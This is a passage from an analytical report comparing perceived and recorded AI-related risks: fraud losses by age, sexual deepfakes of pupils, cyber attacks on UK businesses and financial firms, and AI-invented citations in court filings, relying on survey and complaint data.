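Figures for dollar losses by age come mainly from complaints, but most victims never complain to a federal agency. Gallup's $68 billion estimate for 2025 is meant to cover all victims.

Gallup estimated the national total by multiplying the 5.8% of adults who had personally lost money by 267 million US adults, which gives 15.5 million victims, and then by their mean loss of $4,371. The mean is the weak point because 5.8% of a sample of 5,173 is only about 300 people. A single extra loss of $300,000 among them would raise the mean by about $1,000 and the national total by more than $15 billion, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. The estimate also leaves out some losses, since each respondent described only the household's most expensive scam and Gallup did not ask about children.

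Reporting habits would roughly account for the gap between the survey and the complaints. Victims reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal police, but the FTC's $16 billion is about 24% of Gallup's dollar estimate. Victims report costly scams more often, so the reported share of losses should be higher than the reported share of scams. The comparison is rough because the FTC also receives reports from state agencies and some consumer organisations, and covers somewhat different kinds of fraud. In AARP's survey, 14% of fraud victims had told the FBI or the FTC, close to Gallup's 13%.

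Among victims who reported to nobody, 75% did not think reporting would get their money back, 64% did not think it would stop future scams, and 58% were unsure where to go. In the CFP Board's survey, a quarter of the victims who did not contact law enforcement gave embarrassment or shame as the reason.

Estimates for older people are even less certain. People aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2024. Allowing for unreported fraud, the agency put the true figure between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*. For people of all ages, PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that the agency's estimate for 2024 goes as high as $195.9 billion, compared with $114 billion at the top of Gallup's interval for 2025.

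Under-reporting would not affect comparisons between age groups if every group reported at the same rate, but they probably don't. In an invented example, each age group has 1,000 victims, who report scams at the rates Gallup found, which were 3% for scams below $125, 11% for those from $125 to $1,999, and 20% for those of $2,000 or more.

| | Younger victims | Older victims |
|---|---|---|
| Lost less than $125 | 500 | 200 |
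| Lost $125 to $1,999 | 400 | 400 |
| Lost $2,000 or more | 100 | 400 |
| Reports to the FTC or federal police | 79 | 130 |

Older people make up half of the victims but file 62% of the reports, even though older and younger people who lose the same amount are equally likely to report it. Counting only complaints would therefore make it seem that fraudsters deceive older people more often. Gottfried and colleagues found that victims were also more likely to tell law enforcement about losses that did more financial harm. They did so in 42% of cases where the loss hurt their finances a great deal or a fair amount, and in 16% of cases where it hurt them little or not at all.

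If older people were more ashamed of being deceived than younger people, they might be less likely to report a loss of the same size, and complaints would understate their share. None of these surveys breaks down reporting by both age and size of loss, so it is unclear whether complaints overstate or understate older people's share overall.

Many fraud complaints also lack the person's age. The FBI does not require it, and more than a fifth of the complaints in 2025 came without one. People aged 60 and over account for 37% of all reported losses, but 46% of the losses in complaints that gave an age. The gap is larger in the FTC's records. AARP's *New FBI Report* puts the FTC's total reported losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, of which people aged 50 and over reported $4.3 billion and younger adults $2.3 billion, leaving about 58% of the money with no age recorded.

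### How much of the fraud involves AI

In the Pew survey, 68% of Americans thought AI would make online scams and attacks more common, 4% thought it would make them less common, and 20% were unsure. The FBI published its first figures on AI-related complaints in its 2025 report. It received 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

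The report gives separate AI figures for only two age groups. People aged 17 and under filed 355 AI-related complaints and lost about $126,000 in total. People aged 60 and over filed many more complaints and lost much more money.

| | All internet crime | AI-related |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 |
| Share from people aged 60 and over | 20% | 14% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
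| Share lost by people aged 60 and over | 37% | 39% |
| Average loss per complaint, aged 60 and over | $38,500 | $112,000 |
| Average loss per complaint, everyone else | $16,300 | $28,100 |

Older people's share of AI losses is almost the same as their share of all losses, so the FBI's data give little sign that AI has shifted the financial burden towards or away from them. They file a smaller share of AI-related complaints than of all complaints, but lose far more in each. If AI played a part in the same proportion of complaints at every age, people aged 60 and over would have filed about 4,500 AI-related complaints, not 3,143. Fraudsters may use AI less often against older people, or older victims may notice it less often, and the FBI's figures can't distinguish between the two.

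Investment scams account for at least 71% of the recorded AI-related losses, which doesn't match the popular picture of AI fraud very well. The FBI describes fraudsters who use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or who run investment clubs with faked videos of celebrities and chief executives. Families can guard against "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, by agreeing on a secret password, but these scams cost victims only a little over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI total. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying them, brought in $30 million with AI, out of about $3 billion overall.

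These figures are almost certainly too low. A complaint counts as AI-related only if it mentions AI, so the victim usually has to have noticed that AI was used. Someone who receives a fluent email has little reason to wonder whether a chatbot wrote it. The FBI itself makes this point about investment scams, where AI-related losses were $632 million and total losses were more than $8 billion. The figures also cover only people who complained to the FBI.

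The definition can also include fraud committed without AI. A complaint about a fraudster selling shares in an imaginary AI trading robot would refer to AI even if the fraudster used none. Such complaints would inflate the count, though probably by less than unnoticed AI reduces it.

The FBI's AI count also appears to be rough. The report lists AI-related losses that also involved cryptocurrency as $659 million in one table and $742 million in another. Its breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, which account for $799 million of the losses. Analysts apparently had not assigned a type to the rest, and about a quarter of all complaints to the FBI also lack one.

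Victims report AI involvement more often in surveys than in complaints. Victims surveyed by Gallup thought AI or a deepfake played a part in 12% of scams, about five times the share in the FBI's complaints. If Gallup's estimate of total losses is right and these scams cost as much on average as others, they cost victims about $8 billion. But the 12% is based on fewer than 60 people, and victims can mistake a cloned voice for a real one or a real voice for a clone.

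Consumer Federation of America (2026), a US advocacy group, reaches a similar figure by a different method. It estimates that fraud cost Americans $148 billion in 2025, including unreported losses, and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times what people reported to the FBI, which suggests that the federation multiplied reported losses by the same factor in both cases. Scaling up corrects for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without realising that the fraudster had used AI. The two estimates are therefore similar partly by chance, and neither breaks down AI losses by age.

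### Confidence in spotting a fake

Young adults are the most confident that fraudsters can't fool them. The CFP Board asked people how sure they were that they would recognise different kinds of fraud, and compared those aged 45 and under with older people.

| Share confident of recognising | 45 and under | 46 and over |
|---|---|---|
| A call or voicemail with an AI-generated voice imitating someone they know | 78% | 55% |
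| A video call or message in which AI imitates a person they trust | 73% | 53% |
| A text or email that uses their real name or account details | 69% | 51% |
| All five kinds of fraud in the survey | 46% | 31% |

Another 35% of the older group doubted they could detect any of the five, compared with 19% of the younger group. People of all ages had some sense of which kinds are harder to detect. Overall, 71% trusted themselves to recognise a traditional phone or email scam, 64% an AI-generated voice and 61% a deepfake video. In AARP's survey, too, 64% were confident they could spot scams that use AI.

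Gottfried and colleagues found the same age pattern for scams in general. Among adults under 30, 78% said they knew at least a fair amount about how to avoid them, compared with 64% of those aged 65 and over. In both surveys, the more confident age group had also lost money more often.

Young people can lose money to scams more often without being overconfident, because the number of losses depends on how many attempts a person faces as well as the share they spot. If a 25-year-old faces 300 scam attempts a year and spots 99% of them, while a 70-year-old faces 100 and spots 98%, the younger person falls for three and the older one for two. This happens even though the younger person is better at spotting scams and is right to be more confident.

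Differences in the number of attempts are probably too small to explain the whole gap. In the Pew survey, 61% of adults under 30 received scam calls at least weekly, compared with 68% of those aged 65 and over. For scam texts, the shares were 59% and 53%. But people can report only the attempts they recognised, so someone who mistakes a fake shop for a real one won't count it until the parcel fails to arrive. Young people may therefore face many more attempts than they report, especially on social media, where 32% of the CFP Board's respondents aged 45 and under had encountered fraud, compared with 15% of older ones.

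People may also lose money to different kinds of fraud than the ones they feel confident about spotting. A 30-year-old may be excellent at recognising a cloned voice and still pay for concert tickets that don't exist. The CFP Board asked about losses to all sorts of fraud, so its results can't show whether people who were confident they could recognise an AI-generated voice had ever been fooled by one.

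Older people, by contrast, lost money less often in both surveys but were less sure of themselves, so some of them may be underconfident. Caution could also explain why they lost money less often, since someone who lets a call go to voicemail doesn't need to be able to tell whether the voice is real. AARP found that 16% of people aged 50 and over answer calls from unknown numbers at least half the time, compared with 25% of younger adults.

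People are also less confident that their older relatives would detect fraud. The CFP Board found that 63% of respondents thought their spouse or partner would detect a fraud attempt, but only 46% thought so of their parents and 44% of their grandparents. Just 6% had talked to their grandparents about fraud in the past year, though many respondents may have no living grandparents.

To separate overconfidence from exposure, researchers need to measure confidence and skill in the same people. They could play each person an equal number of real and faked recordings, ask which were fake, and ask how many answers the person expected to get right. Guessing would give a score of about 50%. If a 25-year-old expected 80%, a 70-year-old expected 50%, and both scored 60%, the younger person would be overconfident by 20 points and the older one underconfident by 10, though they were equally good at telling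 real voices from fake ones.

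## Schools and parents on sexual deepfakes of pupils

Schools and parents have to judge the danger of sexual deepfakes to children who may never mention them. A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), schools have reported pupils making and sharing such images of their classmates, mostly girls. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and media, describes a case in October 2023 in which boys at a New Jersey high school made such images of more than 30 girls at the school. Survey estimates range from 1% to 15% of pupils, depending on whether they count pupils who made an image, were depicted in one or had heard about one.

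### Hearing of a case

Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) make the most direct comparison of pupils with adults in *Hand in Hand*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. They asked 1,030 pupils in grades 9–12, 806 teachers of grades 6–12 and 1,018 parents of children in grades 6–12 (sample sizes from K-12 Dive) whether they had heard, during the school year, of a sexual deepfake depicting someone associated with their school or their child's school.

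| Had heard of a sexual deepfake linked to the school | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 15% | 12% |
| Teachers | 11% | 8% |
| Parents | 7% | 10% |

Pupils hear of cases slightly more often than adults do. Some of the gap may arise because the adults' answers covered younger grades and the pupils' did not. Each figure changed by three points, about the smallest change that samples of this size can detect, so it is unclear whether cases became rarer or parents became better informed.

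None of these percentages measures the share of pupils harmed. "Someone" may be a teacher, and many people may hear about the same image. If every school of 1,000 pupils had one victim and 150 pupils heard about it, a survey would find 15%, though only 0.1% were victims. The result would be about the same if one school in seven had one victim and everyone there heard about it. Campaigners who converted the 15% for 2023–24 into 2.3 million US high-school pupils were counting those who had heard of a case.

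The Center for Democracy & Technology mixed up two measures from its own survey in its *October U.S. Newsletter* (2025), which gave 21% as the share of teachers who reported sexual deepfakes at their school. In the full report, 21% is the share whose school had given them a policy on such cases, and 8% is the share who had heard of a case.

### Targets and makers

Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 online in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). It recruited those under 18 through their parents or carers. Among the 724 respondents aged 13 to 17, 6% said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had used technology to make a deepfake nude of them. Twice as many said they personally knew a target, and 1% admitted making such an image of someone else.

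A year later, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 44% had seen sexual content they believed to be AI-generated. Of those, 11% had seen themselves in it, which is about 5% of all the teenagers surveyed, though some of them may have made the images themselves. In the same survey, 8% of all teenagers said they had created AI sexual content, but that includes content showing fictional characters and celebrities as well as classmates.

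| What the survey counted | Source | Share of US teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Heard in the past school year of a case linked to their school | Laird and colleagues | 12% |
| Personally know a target | Thorn | 12% |
| Know that somebody has made one of them | Thorn | 6% |
| Have seen AI sexual content of themselves | Common Sense Media | about 5% |
| Have made AI sexual content of any subject | Common Sense Media | 8% |
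| Have made a sexual deepfake of somebody else | Thorn | 1% |

In Thorn's sample, about 45 teenagers said they had been targets of sexual deepfakes, roughly half as many as said they knew a target. About seven said they had made such an image. The counts of targets and makers could both be accurate, since one maker can target many pupils and some makers are adults. Makers also have a strong reason to lie, because a sexual image of a child is illegal in the United States even when it is fake.

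Surveys elsewhere suggest that the problem extends beyond schools in rich countries. UNICEF USA reports that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said somebody had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries the rate was 1 in 25. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* describes nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17. The 4% rate covers one year, while Thorn's 6% covers a teenager's whole life so far, so comparing them directly understates the rate in these countries. But the 4% includes images made by anyone, so the rate for images made by classmates must be lower.

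### Girls worry more, but boys report more

In the Common Sense Media survey, 67% of teenagers (71% of girls and 62% of boys) were at least somewhat worried that somebody would depict them in a deepfake without their consent. The Independent's *Teenagers increasingly concerned about AI being used to create photos of them* (2026) covers a survey in which three in five 8- to 17-year-olds worried about inappropriate AI images of themselves. An image that could circulate for years is worth worrying about even if it is unlikely, so these shares don't mean that teenagers overestimate a 6% risk.

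Girls' greater worry is consistent with what is known about the cases. Among pupils who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school in 2023–24, 51% said girls and women were more likely to be depicted, and 14% said boys and men. Of the 24 young people who told Thorn they had made a sexual deepfake, about three-quarters had depicted someone female.

Yet when surveys ask teenagers about themselves, boys report being targets at least as often as girls. In Thorn's data, 7% of boys and 5% of girls report being targets, as do 10% of boys and 4% of girls aged 13 and 14. Common Sense Media's figures imply that about 6% of all boys and 3% of all girls had seen AI sexual content of themselves. If these answers are right, boys are in more danger than girls but worry less.

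There are reasons to doubt that. Thorn's result for the youngest group comes from about 15 boys and five girls. Girls may also not know about images of themselves that boys share with each other. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) found that 18% of boys had heard of a case at their school, compared with 13% of girls.

Some boys may also have answered carelessly or as a joke. Among those same 13- and 14-year-olds, 11% of boys and 4% of girls told Thorn they had used Hinge, a dating app for adults. Thorn says its figures for dating apps match its earlier research, but that research could contain careless or joking answers too. Alternatively, some boys may be describing real blackmail by criminals who use fake images, a different danger from the one girls face from classmates. Thorn says the figure for younger boys needs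 more investigation.

### Worried teachers without instructions

Education Week (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 US teachers, principals and district leaders in September 2024, and over half were somewhat or very concerned that pupils would make deepfakes of their peers or of staff. That share was several times the share of teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, though the survey question covered deepfakes of every kind.

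Schools' preparation lags well behind this concern. In the 2025 survey by Laird and colleagues, 69% of teachers said their school or district had not shared any policy on sexual deepfakes, and 10% were unsure. Only 10% said their training had covered whom to tell if a pupil received or saw such an image, and 9% said it had covered how to protect the privacy of the pupil depicted. In November 2026, *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reported new survey data showing that many educators were still not well informed about the risk.

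Schools need a policy on sexual deepfakes before their first case. More teachers have a policy (21%) than heard of a case (8%), but the chance of a case adds up over time. If 8% of teachers heard of one each year, and each year's chance were independent, about 34% would hear of at least one within five years (1 − 0.92⁵). Most of them would have to deal with it without a policy.

Schools' guidance on sexual deepfakes tends to focus on punishment. In the 2025 survey, 40% of pupils had received some guidance. For 15% it had made clear how the school would punish a pupil who shared a deepfake, and for 11% it had explained whom to tell. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *In Deep Trouble* (2024) likewise concluded that schools concentrated on serious consequences for perpetrators without supporting victims. Support for victims has improved a little, but in 2025 only 27% of teachers reported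 that their school had offered victims any help with reporting the image or having it removed.

Four in five pupils and three in four parents thought criminal penalties would effectively stop pupils from sharing sexual deepfakes, so they might not object to the emphasis on penalties. However, penalties apply only after an adult has found out.

Parents hear the least from schools about sexual deepfakes. Government Technology's *Policies Needed to Curb Deepfake Sexual Harassment* reports that only 4% of parents in the 2024 survey said their child's school had told them about the risks and penalties. In PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, says many parents wrongly assume that schools are dealing with the problem. If he is right, that assumption may give parents a false sense of safety.

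UK headteachers are also more aware of deepfakes than prepared for them. A polling firm surveyed 500 of them in June 2026 for Aidos' *In Plain Sight* (2026). In the survey, 93% knew that criminals use AI to make deepfakes from pictures on school websites and social media, and 49% said their school had experienced misuse or manipulation of a pupil's image, or attempted extortion. *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026) gives a lower figure for what may be the same survey, and reports that fewer than half of heads said their process for getting consent to use pupils' images addressed AI deepfakes.

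Aidos sells software that disguises pupils' faces in school photographs, so it stands to gain if heads are alarmed. Its question also covers far more than sexual images made by classmates. But even if the 49% figure is accurate, the risk to each pupil could be small, because each head was reporting on a whole school. If one pupil in 1,000 were a victim and cases fell at random, about half of all schools with 700 pupils would have at least one victim.

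### Silent victims and inflated answers

Adults may hear of few cases because victims keep quiet. Thorn asked the 45 teenagers who had been targets of sexual deepfakes what they did, and asked teenagers who had not been targets what they would do.

| | Would do | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted family member | 72% | 48% |
| Report the person to the school | 45% | 34% |
| Report the person to the police | 51% | 30% |

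Parents who ask their children whether they would speak up about a sexual deepfake are likely to get an overly optimistic answer. Among teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, Common Sense Media found that 42% would feel comfortable talking to a parent about disturbing examples, but only 13% to a teacher or school counsellor. More than half of all teenagers said they would be more likely to tell an adult if they knew they wouldn't be blamed. The fear of blame has some basis, as one Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making sexual AI images of her and her friends.

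Schools may also settle cases without creating an official record. Of the 37 teachers in the 2025 survey who knew of a pupil sharing a sexual deepfake, 39% said the pupil received counselling and only 24% said somebody reported the pupil to law enforcement. The group is very small, but if it is typical, police figures would miss most of the cases schools know about.

According to PBS, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received reports of 440,000 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2025, up from 4,700 in the whole of 2023. This is the best-known official count, but it includes images from any source, so we can infer little from the increase about how many pupils have become victims.

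Besides counting the same case more than once, surveys can overstate incidents if some pupils say yes to most questions. In the 2025 survey, 21% of pupils whose schools used AI for many purposes said they had heard of a sexual deepfake linked to the school, compared with 6% of those whose schools used it for few or none. Laird and colleagues treat this as a sign that risk rises with the use of AI in schools. The difference could equally arise because pupils who tend to say yes report both more uses of AI and more incidents.

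A few careless answers distort a survey most when the true rate is low. If 3% of teenagers were targets of sexual deepfakes and 3% of the rest carelessly said yes, the survey would find about 6%, and about half of the apparent victims would not be victims. The same carelessness would hardly change a finding that two-thirds are worried.

Thorn's figures are hard to reconcile with what teachers say. In a high school of 1,000 pupils, 6% would be 60 targets. If a third of them told the school, it would receive about 20 reports, or five a year over four years. Yet 92% of teachers had not heard of a case in the latest year. School leaders may keep nearly all reports from their staff. If they don't, either many of the images teenagers describe have nothing to do with school or some of the answers are false. Researchers could narrow down the explanations by surveying pupils and counting the reports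 heads receive in the same schools.

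## Organisations: cyber attacks and errors made by AI

Organisations can misjudge their risk from AI just as people can. Researchers can compare what organisations say with what happens to them for cyber attacks, which criminals increasingly prepare with AI, and for errors that AI systems make in an organisation's own work, such as an invented court case that a lawyer cites to a judge. Larger businesses report more cyber attacks than smaller ones and do more to prevent them, so attention broadly follows the recorded danger. Courts catch invented citations mainly in filings from small law practices and people without a lawyer. Both records leave out attacks and errors that nobody noticed.

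### Attacks and defences by size of business

The best figures on attacks come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK government's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos surveyed random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, speaking to the person most responsible for cyber security in each.

Companies that sell security products and services also publish many surveys, but they profit when their customers are alarmed. For example, Financial Reporter's *Financial services firms under-investing in AI security, new research warns* quotes the technology chief of ANS, an IT supplier, as saying that overconfidence is giving financial firms "a false sense of security" and that they need to spend more to protect their AI systems. That may be true, but a supplier would be unlikely to publish the opposite finding.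 Government departments have their own policies to justify, but they publish their methods, and an independent regulator checks them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) calls the survey an important source of evidence.

| Share of UK businesses | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
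|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Suffered a cyber crime in the past year | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Have a board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal policy on cyber risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |

The top row includes failed attempts. About half of the businesses that identified any incident identified only phishing, meaning fraudulent emails or websites that try to trick staff. Cyber crimes are the smaller set of incidents that meet a legal definition.

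Concern also rises with business size. Every large business in the sample called cyber security a high priority for its senior managers, while 30% of micro businesses called it a low priority. The respondent in a micro business is often the owner giving a first-hand opinion, whereas an IT manager at a large company is guessing what the directors think. Even so, in these figures the order of business sizes by concern matches their order by recorded attacks.

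Attention matches recorded attacks less closely across sectors. Similar shares of businesses identified attacks in transport and storage (45%), construction (45%) and finance and insurance (44%), but the share with a board member responsible for cyber security was 17% in transport, 24% in construction and 54% in finance. Banks have more money to steal and must answer to regulators, so they may have good reason to do more at the same rate of attack. The transport figures come from only 85 businesses, so the attack rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but the gap in board responsibility between transport and finance is too wide to be due to chance.

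Among charities with incomes below £100,000, the share that treated cyber security as a high priority fell from 64% to 53% in a year, and the share that sought outside guidance fell from 32% to 21%, but their rate of identified attacks, now 22%, did not change significantly. Some interviewees in smaller organisations blamed the reduced attention on tight budgets rather than a belief that they were safe.

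### What an attack costs

Most attacks cost little. Among affected businesses, the median estimate for the cost of the most disruptive incident was £0, and only 5% put it above £4,000. Since 43% of businesses identified an incident, about 2% of all businesses lose more than £4,000 to a single incident in a year (0.43 × 0.05), so an owner who expects no such loss next year will usually be right.

Rare, large losses are hard to measure. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) cites other UK government research that puts the average cost of a significant attack at nearly £195,000 and the national cost at £14.7 billion a year. In the breaches survey, the 5% with losses above £4,000 represent about 31,000 businesses. If they bore the whole £14.7 billion, they would have lost about £480,000 each. The survey is compatible with the national estimate only if a few very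 large losses make up much of the total, or if the survey misses the worst cases. DSIT and the Home Office accept that it is hard to capture rare, very costly incidents in a survey of this size.

A cyber attack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks, affected more than 5,000 suppliers and cost the UK economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A survey that asks organisations whether they have been attacked could miss many of those suppliers, because they were harmed by an attack on another company.

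### Fewer attacks, or less detection

Small businesses may identify fewer attacks because criminals target them less, or because they overlook more of the attacks they face. If they overlook enough, they could be attacked more often than large businesses, the reverse of the order in the table. Suppose that criminals attack 80% of small businesses and 75% of large ones, but that 50% of the small victims notice, compared with 90% of the large ones. A survey would then find rates of 40% and 68%, close to the actual survey figures.

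Some evidence supports this explanation. Only 48% of all businesses use security-monitoring tools or monitor what users do on their systems, compared with 80% of medium businesses and 91% of large ones. DSIT and the Home Office also suggest that smaller organisations may be worse at identifying attacks.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, suggests that better monitoring is not the only reason large businesses report more attacks. Victims notice a successful ransomware attack, so weak monitoring can hardly hide it, yet 7% of large businesses reported ransomware, compared with 1% of all businesses. Attackers also have a reason to target large companies, which can afford bigger ransoms. However, the 7% includes failed attempts, which large companies are more likely to spot, and represents only about 11 of the 155 large businesses surveyed.

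The number of staff doesn't explain the pattern either. If each employee attracted attacks independently, and a business with 5 staff had a 42% chance of identifying an attack, a business with 50 staff would have a chance above 99% (1 − 0.58¹⁰). The actual figure for medium businesses is 65%. Criminals may target companies rather than individual employees, or security managers in larger companies may not count the routine attempts that their filters block. In the second case, large businesses under-report attacks too, for a different reason.

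A study could separate how often organisations are attacked from how often they notice by counting attacks independently. Researchers would install the same monitoring software on the email and networks of randomly chosen organisations of every size, record attempts for six months, and then ask the usual survey question. If small organisations reported fewer attempts than large ones but the software recorded equal numbers, differences in detection would explain the gap. A cheaper version would send consenting organisations identical, harmless phishing emails and count how many the person in charge of security learned of. Organisations that agreed would probably be more careful than average, so the study would probably underestimate how much goes unnoticed.

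### How much of this is AI

Few organisations know whether an attacker used AI. In interviews for the breaches survey, most interviewees knew of no specific case but assumed AI was involved. They worried that staff would find well-written phishing emails harder to recognise, and thought phishing had become easier to carry out and more common.

The share of businesses in the survey that experienced phishing fell from 42% in 2023/24 to 38% in 2025/26, while impersonation fell from 17% to 12% and ransomware from 3% to 1%. The interviewees could still be right, because the survey counts a business once each year whether it receives ten fraudulent emails or a thousand. Among businesses that identified an attack, the share that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5% in a year, so the attacks that succeed may be doing more damage.

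Businesses' own use of AI is a separate source of exposure, because staff can leak data through AI tools and attackers can manipulate the tools. Of the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks and 31% had no plans to introduce any. Some of those without practices had not started using AI, so they had nothing to secure yet. Of all businesses, 45% said AI was not relevant to them. That may be true of their own work, but criminals can still use AI against them.

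Leaders who answered the World Economic Forum's survey were more worried about AI and better prepared for it. Among them, 87% named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, and 64% said their organisation checked the security of its AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. The 24% in the UK survey differs mostly because of sampling, since it represents a population of mainly tiny businesses. When the Forum compares organisations by headcount, it counts employers with up to 1,000 staff as small, and many of those would count as large in the UK.

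### Councils, hospitals and utilities

The breaches survey covers no public bodies outside education, so it gives no attack rate for councils or public hospitals. It groups water companies with manufacturers, and its 101 finance and insurance businesses are too few to separate small banks from large ones.

In the Forum's survey, 37% of non-governmental organisations and 23% of public-sector bodies rated their own cyber resilience as insufficient, compared with 11% of private companies. Resilience here means the ability to limit the damage that an attack does to an organisation's main goals. Public bodies were therefore more likely than companies to see themselves as poorly prepared, which suggests they are not complacent. A shortage of skills may partly explain their low ratings, as 57% of public-sector respondents named it as a challenge.

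Overall, the share of organisations that said their resilience exceeded their requirements rose from 9% to 19% in a year. Each organisation assessed itself against its own interpretation of those requirements, and the World Economic Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. Nobody has tested whether the confident organisations recover faster from attacks.

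Breach rates alone would also be a poor guide to the danger at a utility, because a survey would count an attack on a dam as one incident, just like a fraudulent email to a hairdresser. In April 2025 a hacker opened a floodgate at a Norwegian hydropower dam and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours, about 7 million litres in total.

### Banks, insurers and their regulators

Financial firms face both attacks and errors. In late 2025 APRA, the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined how a selected group of large firms used AI. It then warned in a letter that risk management was not keeping pace with the adoption of AI (APRA, 2026). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026), the regulator found that boards were keen on AI's benefits but relied too much on vendors' presentations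 and summaries, and paid too little attention to risks such as unpredictable behaviour by AI models and the effect on critical operations.

Relying on vendors matters because they see the risks differently. Retail Banker International reports a 2026 global survey in which 35% of AI vendors gave priority to attacks that use AI or target it, compared with 50% of financial firms and 57% of regulators. For cyber and operational resilience, the figures were 32% of vendors, 46% of firms and 59% of regulators, a wider gap between vendors and regulators. Vendors may understand their own systems best, but they also have a reason to play down the dangers of what they sell. A board that learns about AI mainly from vendors is likely to hear less about attacks than it would from its own security staff or its regulator. APRA chose which firms to examine, and all were large, so its finding may not hold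 for small banks.

In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were exposing the public to potentially serious harm by waiting to see how AI develops, according to *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* (Jones, 2026). The FCA has argued that its existing rules are flexible enough to cover AI, as Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* explains. These rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. The committee blamed the authorities instead of the firms, and the dispute is over whether the rules are adequate, so it is weak evidence that banks themselves underestimate the risk.

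The FCA's September 2026 review of the most advanced AI models concluded that financial firms were using the models to find flaws in their own systems faster than the firms could fix them, according to MLex's *Financial firms struggle to address AI-discovered cyber flaws, UK FCA says* (2026). The models also exposed weaknesses in how firms control access and track which systems depend on which, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience*.

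Attackers can look for the same flaws, so the time a business takes to install a fix matters more as AI improves. In the breaches survey, only 34% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, compared with 73% of large businesses. Ipsos collected the answers in late 2025, before a further year of rapid progress in AI, so the survey's attack rates may already understate the danger.

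### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and references, and a lawyer who does not look them up may cite them to a judge. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material of this kind. He has also developed software that checks references, which could give him an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but each entry names the decision, so anybody can check it.

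The database had 712 decisions from around the world by December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Vaquill, a company that sells access to US legal texts, counted 2,184 in October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States. US cases that involved a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. As with other incident databases, some of the rise may be because judges are more alert and more people send in cases. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* notes that the database is crowd-sourced and therefore not definitive.

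People without a lawyer account for most of the recorded US cases of AI-tainted court filings. In October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, counted 160 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. A year later, Vaquill counted 885 and 587. The total had grown more than fivefold, but the share involving people without a lawyer had risen only from 58% to 60%.

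Pfefferkorn also looked up the size of the law firms, which the database does not record. The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers who practised alone, 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and 11 were larger firms, two of which had more than 1,000 lawyers.

Small practices therefore account for 90% of the firms that courts caught, but comparing their rate with that of larger firms requires knowing how many court documents each group files. If small practices file 70% of all court documents, their rate is about four and a half times that of larger firms (116/70 against 11/30). If they file 90%, the two rates are nearly equal. Pfefferkorn describes the US profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so part of the imbalance must reflect their numbers. She suggests that heavy caseloads and limited support make small practices more likely to rely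 on AI. A large firm may also have staff who catch an invented case before the firm files it.

The chance of getting caught may also differ between filers. Many of the self-represented people in Charlotin's database were suing banks or other large companies, including Citibank, PNC Bank and Capital One. Lawyers for such companies have the time and subscriptions to look up every case the other side cites. When neither side has a lawyer, an invented case may go unnoticed unless the judge checks it.

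### What filers believed, and what it cost them

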